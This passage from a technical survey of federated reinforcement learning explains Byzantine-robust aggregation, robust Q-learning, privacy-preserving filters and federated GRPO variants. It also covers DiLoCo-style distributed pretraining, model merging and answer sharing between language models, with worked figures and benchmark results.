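To bring the average squared gradient below ε, each agent needs a number of trajectories proportional to

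$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{N^{2/3}} + f^{4/3}\right),$$

where f is the share of faulty agents. This is less than a linear speedup, since eight honest agents each need a quarter of the trajectories that one agent needs, instead of an eighth. With the constants set to 1, ten agents of which three are faulty each need 42% of what one agent needs, against 22% if all ten are honest. Adding more agents can't bring the figure below 20% if the faulty share stays at 30%.

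Fan and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them faulty, on CartPole, a lunar landing task and half cheetah, with ten runs each. In one test, the faulty agents multiplied their gradients by −2.5. If the seven honest gradients all equal g, the sum is 7g − 7.5g = −0.5g, so plain averaging moves the policy in the wrong direction. On half cheetah, federated methods without a filter did worse than a single agent, and they failed to learn at all when the faulty agents acted at random. FedPG-BR, which has a filter, did about as well as it did with ten honest agents. It did only slightly worse when the attackers knew how the filter worked and tried to stay just inside its limits.

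All the agents practised the same task, and Fan and colleagues leave differing environments to future work. Their method needs a trustworthy server with its own copy of the environment for step 5. A simulator provides one, but a server that coordinates robots in a hundred homes cannot practise in a home itself.

### Robust Q-learning

*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) protects Q-learning by avoiding local updates. As in Maity and Mitra's earlier method, the agents upload averaged targets computed from the shared table, which brings honest uploads close together. The server combines the uploads with a trimmed mean and updates the table once. The agents learn from continuous paths through the environment, whereas the earlier method used a simulator that could start in any state.

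If each agent has T samples and spends at least a share λ of its time on every state–action pair, the largest error in the table is, leaving out logarithms and factors for the horizon, about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N T}} + \frac{f}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}.$$

More experience reduces both terms, so faulty agents can't cause a permanent error. Adding agents reduces only the first term. With 1% of agents faulty, the two terms are equal at 10,000 agents, and adding more helps little. Their earlier method, which split the agents into groups and took the median of the group averages, had √f in place of f, which makes the second term ten times as large when 1% of agents are faulty.

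Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid an error of about f/√T. They construct two environments with slightly different rewards, where the faulty agents can send reports that make the data look the same, so the server cannot distinguish the two environments.

In a simulation with 2,000 agents, 100 states and 50 actions, two faulty agents ruined plain averaging. Each added 10,000 to its messages, and together they shifted the average by 10, a large error when no correct entry could exceed about 33. The robust method stayed stable, and in further tests its final error was about 0.01 with 1% of agents faulty. Four kinds of attack gave nearly the same result.

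The guarantee holds only if several honest agents visit every part of the environment. If only one warehouse robot ever visits the loading dock, the server cannot check that robot's reports against any others. So when agents cover different areas, the theorem requires that fewer than half of the agents visiting any state–action pair are faulty.

### Filtering what the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides the individual uploads that these filters compare. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) therefore describes privacy and resilience to faulty agents as contradictory goals. *FORTA* (2025) discusses one solution, which is to compute the distances between uploads under encryption so that the server can identify outliers without seeing what each agent sent.

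The choice of filter affects how much computation is needed. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), additions and multiplications on hidden data take less computation than comparisons. A filter based on distances, like FedPG-BR's, needs 45 distances for ten agents and then a few comparisons. A median or trimmed mean compares the agents' values for every weight, which means 100,000 rounds of comparisons for a policy with 100,000 weights. *PRoVeFL* (2026) notes that existing methods that combine privacy with protection against faulty agents often have high overhead or require more trust, and that some only clip the uploads. Clipping limits the damage from faulty agents but doesn't identify them. With a limit of 2, the average for the five agents above would be 1.2 instead of 200.8.

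Differential privacy also interferes with robust aggregation. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that clipping and noise change the statistics a robust rule relies on. If each agent adds its own noise with z = 1 to a policy of 100,000 weights, two honest updates that were identical and no longer than S end up about 450S apart. Distance then can't be used to pick out a faulty update of length S.

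## How is averaging used in reinforcement learning of language models?

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a trajectory is a complete answer. Developers first *pretrain* a model by training it to predict the next token of existing text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Hospitals, banks and software companies may each have problems suited to reinforcement learning that they cannot pool for legal or commercial reasons. Each can be an agent in a federation.

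Language models are far larger than the networks used for robots. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight.

### Scores within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works without a critic. The model writes K answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer k is a score that measures how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average:

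$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the K rewards and s is their standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this score, and the rest of the update is PPO's clipped objective. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct answers score 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

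Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If one agent's two answers earn 0.50 and 0.52 and another's earn 0 and 1, both agents compute scores of −1 and +1. A prompt that the model solves once in eight attempts also produces scores as large as one that it solves seven times in eight.

In *FGRPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores aren't comparable between agents whose prompts differ in difficulty. A modest gain on easy problems can produce as large a gradient as a substantial gain on hard ones, and these gradients interfere when the server averages them. A shared critic, as in FedRAC, would give the agents a common reference, but GRPO has no critic.

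### Favouring agents that make progress

FGRPO compares each agent with its own past instead. A round runs as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the global weights θ.
2. Each agent makes H local GRPO steps, writing new answers with its current local model before each one.
3. The agent uploads its weights $\theta_i$ and its average reward $\bar R_i$ over the last few local steps.
4. The server subtracts the agent's running average from earlier rounds, $b_i$, and divides by the usual size of its fluctuations, $s_i$. The resulting gain determines the coefficient:

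$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{\bar R_i - b_i}{s_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\text{gain}_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\text{gain}_j/\tau}}.$$

5. The server computes the average change in weights (the negative of the pseudo-gradient), $\Delta = \sum_i p_i(\theta_i-\theta)$, and applies it with an Adam-style update.

The lower the constant τ, the more strongly the server favors agents with larger gains. Chen and colleagues lowered it from 2.5 towards 1.5 during training. If one of five agents has a gain of 1 and the others have a gain of 0, its coefficient is 27% at the start and 33% at the end, compared with 20% under equal coefficients. The rule resembles FGRL, which did worse than equal coefficients in the robot experiments of Tun and colleagues.

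Chen and colleagues tested FGRPO with five agents and four models of 3 to 11 billion weights that accept text and images. The agents trained only *LoRA adapters*, pairs of small matrices A and B whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. This keeps messages small, but the server averages A and B separately, which isn't the same as averaging their products. The difference is small if the agents stay close to their common starting point.

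One dataset contained reasoning problems, divided unevenly by difficulty, and the other contained geometry questions, divided unevenly by shape. FGRPO had the highest overall accuracy for all four models on both datasets. It beat the best of FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of around 1 point. The gains were largest on hard problems. Qwen3-VL-4B reached 18.8% accuracy on them with FGRPO, compared with 14.4% with FedProx and 8.4% with FedAvg. FGRPO can do worse on easy problems, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 55.4% with FGRPO and 60.9% with FedAvg.

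Chen and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls like 1/√T over T rounds, but only down to a floor of

$$\frac{4c_{\max}^2}{c_{\min}^2}\;e^{2M/\tau}\Big(\kappa^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{H}\Big).$$

Here κ measures how much the agents' gradients differ, σ is the gradient noise, M is the largest possible gain, τ is at its lowest setting, and the constants c bound Adam's rescaling. Neither longer training nor more agents lower the floor. The exponential factor is 1 for equal coefficients. At τ = 1.5, it is 3.8 for M = 1 and 55 for M = 3. The guarantee gets worse as the server becomes more selective, so it can't explain why FGRPO beat FedAvg.

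### Favouring agents with varied rewards

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-GRPO*, use a different signal. Their coefficients are

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of rewards within agent i's groups, averaged over its prompts. An agent that solves every prompt half the time has $\sigma_i = 0.5$, and one that solves every prompt nine times in ten has $\sigma_i = 0.3$, so their coefficients are 62.5% and 37.5%. The two methods disagree about an agent stuck at 50%. It makes no progress, so FGRPO gives it little influence, but its answers still vary, so Fed-GRPO gives it a lot.

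Fed-GRPO also changes local training. The server broadcasts the mean of the agents' average rewards, $\mu$, and the standard deviation between agents, $\sigma_\mu$. Each agent then multiplies the objective for prompt q, whose answers have an average reward of $\bar r_q$, by

$$1+\lambda\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mu-\bar r_q}{\sigma_\mu}\Big).$$

With μ = 0.5, $\sigma_\mu$ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a prompt with an average reward of 0.25 counts 1.42 times and one with 0.75 counts 0.58 times. This *reward calibration* gives more weight to prompts on which the agent lags behind the federation. It can't help with a prompt the model never solves, because every score on that prompt is zero.

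The third change is to send only the weights that local training altered. In a preliminary test by Guo and colleagues, more than 96% of the weights were unchanged after five local steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain why in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. Language models usually compute with a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. At the usual learning rate of 0.000003, one Adam step moves a weight by about 0.000003, but a weight of 0.01 must change by about 0.00004 for the change to survive rounding.

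Guo and colleagues report 32-fold lossless compression, but that figure is based on the number of weights sent, not the number of bytes. Each 2-byte value also needs a 4-byte position, so the upload shrinks from 6,794 MB to 646 MB, or about 11-fold.

Five agents trained on mathematics problems, with one difficulty level per agent, for 12 rounds of five local steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

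| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Each agent alone | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| FedAvg, by number of examples | 37.1 | 65.7 |
| FedAvg, equal coefficients | 36.4 | 65.4 |
| FGRPO | 38.5 | 65.8 |
| Fed-GRPO | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| All data in one place | 40.2 | 66.4 |

With the smaller model, FedAvg did worse than training alone. Fed-GRPO beat FGRPO by only about half a point with both models, and Guo and colleagues evaluated the best checkpoint of each run, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. The new coefficients alone raised the 3B model from 37.1 to 38.0, still below FGRPO's score, and reward calibration added the remaining point.

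Agents can also drop the least important changes. Sending only half of the changes barely reduced accuracy, but sending only a fifth reduced the 3B model's accuracy to 36.8%, below that of agents training alone.

### Long rounds in pretraining

DiLoCo applies the same idea to pretraining. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to train one model in several data centres with slow connections between them. Each data centre is an agent. It makes H local steps with AdamW on its own share of the text and uploads its change in weights. The server averages the changes to get Δ and applies them with *Nesterov momentum*, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

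$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha(\mu m + \Delta).$$

Miahi and Belilovsky use μ = 0.9 and α = 0.7, which makes the first step 1.33Δ. If the agents keep moving in the same direction, the steps grow towards 7Δ. Setting μ = 0 and α = 1 gives FedAvg, but Douillard and colleagues found that both plain averaging and Adam on the server performed poorly. Adam was unstable until they raised its constant ε to 0.1.

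The DiLoCo experiments used eight agents to train a partly pretrained model of 150 million weights, with 500 local steps per round. DiLoCo reached a *perplexity* of 15.02, where lower values mean better prediction of unseen text. Gradient averaging reached 15.30 with the same computation and 500 times as many exchanges. Raising the number of local steps per round, H, from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving the agents text from different topic clusters made little difference to the final result.

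### Replacing the plain average

Adding agents improved perplexity in those experiments, with little gain beyond eight, but each new agent also added computation. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) kept total computation fixed and found that the loss rose steadily with more agents. The paper also points out that DiLoCo's averaging step is the same operation as *model merging*, in which developers combine several specialised versions of one pretrained model. Merging researchers have developed ways to keep the versions' changes from interfering with one another, and any of these methods can replace the average.

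The table compares such methods on a model of 178 million weights, with eight agents, 30 local steps and no server momentum. A lower loss is better.

| How the server combined the changes | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.990 |
| TIES: drop small changes, then average those that agree in sign with the majority | 2.997 |
| DARE: drop changes at random and enlarge the rest | 2.993 |
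| TSV-M: separate the agents' main directions | 3.160 |
| Iso-C: equalise the strength of all directions | 2.929 |
| Iso-CTS: Iso-C plus directions specific to each agent | 2.986 |
| For comparison: gradient averaging at every step | 2.881 |

Iso-C closes more than half the gap to gradient averaging. It splits each matrix of average changes into independent directions, each with a strength, and gives every direction the mean strength. For example, strengths of 10, 1 and 1 would all become 4. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the strongest directions. A version with momentum, called IsoLoCo, had a loss of 2.889, compared with 2.950 for DiLoCo. Only reducing the strengths above the mean gave a loss of 2.894, while only raising those below it gave 2.931.

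IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of agents. With 128 agents, IsoLoCo's loss was 3.160 and DiLoCo's was 3.355. The advantage shrank with longer rounds, and at 240 local steps the losses were 2.991 for IsoLoCo and 3.008 for DiLoCo.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that plain averaging beat both Iso-C and TIES on the team's models, which contradicts the Iso-C result of Horoi and colleagues. The team suggests that merging methods suit models that trained separately for a long time on different data, whereas its server merges part of the model at almost every step. But each part trains for 24 steps between merges, close to the 30 of Horoi and colleagues, so round length alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences in tuning might explain it, because Horoi and colleagues had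 to search a much wider range of server learning rates for the merging methods.

The DeepMind team found a useful alternative, *radial-directional averaging*, which averages the lengths and the directions of the agents' changes separately. The changes are almost at right angles to one another, so ordinary averaging of 16 changes of equal length gives a vector only a quarter as long. Radial-directional averaging preserves the length. With 16 agents and a model of 2 billion weights, using it for everything except the token embeddings raised average accuracy from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tasks and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tasks. The differences were smaller with eight agents.

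### DiLoCo with GRPO

Neither merging study tested its methods in reinforcement learning. The closest precedent the DeepMind team cites is a 2024 paper by Ramé and colleagues on averaging the weights of policies trained with rewards. Miahi and Belilovsky did test ordinary DiLoCo with GRPO, and they describe the result as the first demonstration of this kind for language models.

Four agents trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. DiLoCo stayed close to gradient averaging in most settings. Miahi and Belilovsky chose the longest rounds that remained stable, which were much shorter than in pretraining, with 8 local steps for three of the models and 4 for the other. Separate machines write the answers and receive new weights only at the end of a round, so in the later local steps an agent learns from answers written by an older version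 of its policy.

For the 7-billion-weight model, one upload of changes takes 30.5 GB, because the server's optimiser needs 4 bytes per entry, compared with 2 bytes for each 16-bit weight. Gradient averaging would send that much at each of the eight steps. PULSELoCo, a compressed version, cuts the upload to 1.77 GB by sending only the changes large enough to alter a 16-bit weight and saving the rest for later rounds. It sometimes learned more slowly than DiLoCo at first but matched it by the end.

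### Sharing answers instead of weights

Agents can also share the answers they generate. In *F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026), agents with different models train on each other's answers. The agents never merge their models, so the models can differ in size and the order of their hidden units doesn't matter. Each agent also needs to generate only part of the answers it trains on, which helps because generation is the slowest part of GRPO.

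For each token in its answers, an agent sends the token and the probability its model gave it, which together take 8 bytes. With the settings of Guo and colleagues, five local steps use 2,560 answers. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, an agent uploads about 20 MB, compared with 646 MB for the changed weights and 6,794 MB for the full model. With five agents, each also downloads 82 MB of answers from the others.

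For a model with d weights of 2 bytes each, sending answers takes less traffic than sending the full model if an agent produces fewer than d/4 tokens per round. Sending answers therefore suits large models and short rounds. It does not suit small adapters, since an adapter with 10 million weights takes only 20 MB. The Atari agents of Nair and colleagues produced experience far larger than their network, so sending it would have taken more traffic than sending the network.

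But an answer from another model is off-policy. When Blagoev and colleagues had models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights train on each other's answers without any correction, both did much worse than alone. F-TIS makes two corrections:

- It multiplies each token's contribution by the importance ratio between the learner's policy and the author's, capped at 2.
- It ignores an answer with a negative score if the learner's own policy is very different from the author's. Pushing the learner away from text that it would never have produced can make other improbable tokens more likely, and the output can degenerate into gibberish.

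On the school mathematics problems used for training, F-TIS improved more slowly at first but ended with about the same accuracy as training alone. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems that the models had not trained on. "Coder" models specialise in programming.

| Models A and B | A alone | A with B | B alone | B with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 1.5B and general 3B | 40.6 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
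| Coder 1.5B and coder 3B | 41.0 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 59.0 |
| General 1.5B and coder 1.5B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| General 3B and coder 3B | 57.5 | 52.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| General 3B and general 3B with LoRA | 57.5 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 56.0 |

The general 3B model, the strongest when trained alone, lost 3.5 to 6.2 points in every partnership, so its owner would have had little reason to take part. Most of the weaker partners gained. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

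In these tests, one model wrote the whole group of answers to a prompt. When the two models split each group, performance fell, mainly for the 3B model. Blagoev and colleagues had expected this, because each answer is then scored against the average of both models instead of the average of the model that wrote it.

Sharing answers gives up the privacy that motivates FGRPO and Fed-GRPO, because the other agents see the answers and need the prompts to learn from them. It suits partners who train on public problems and want to divide the work of generating answers, but not hospitals with confidential records.
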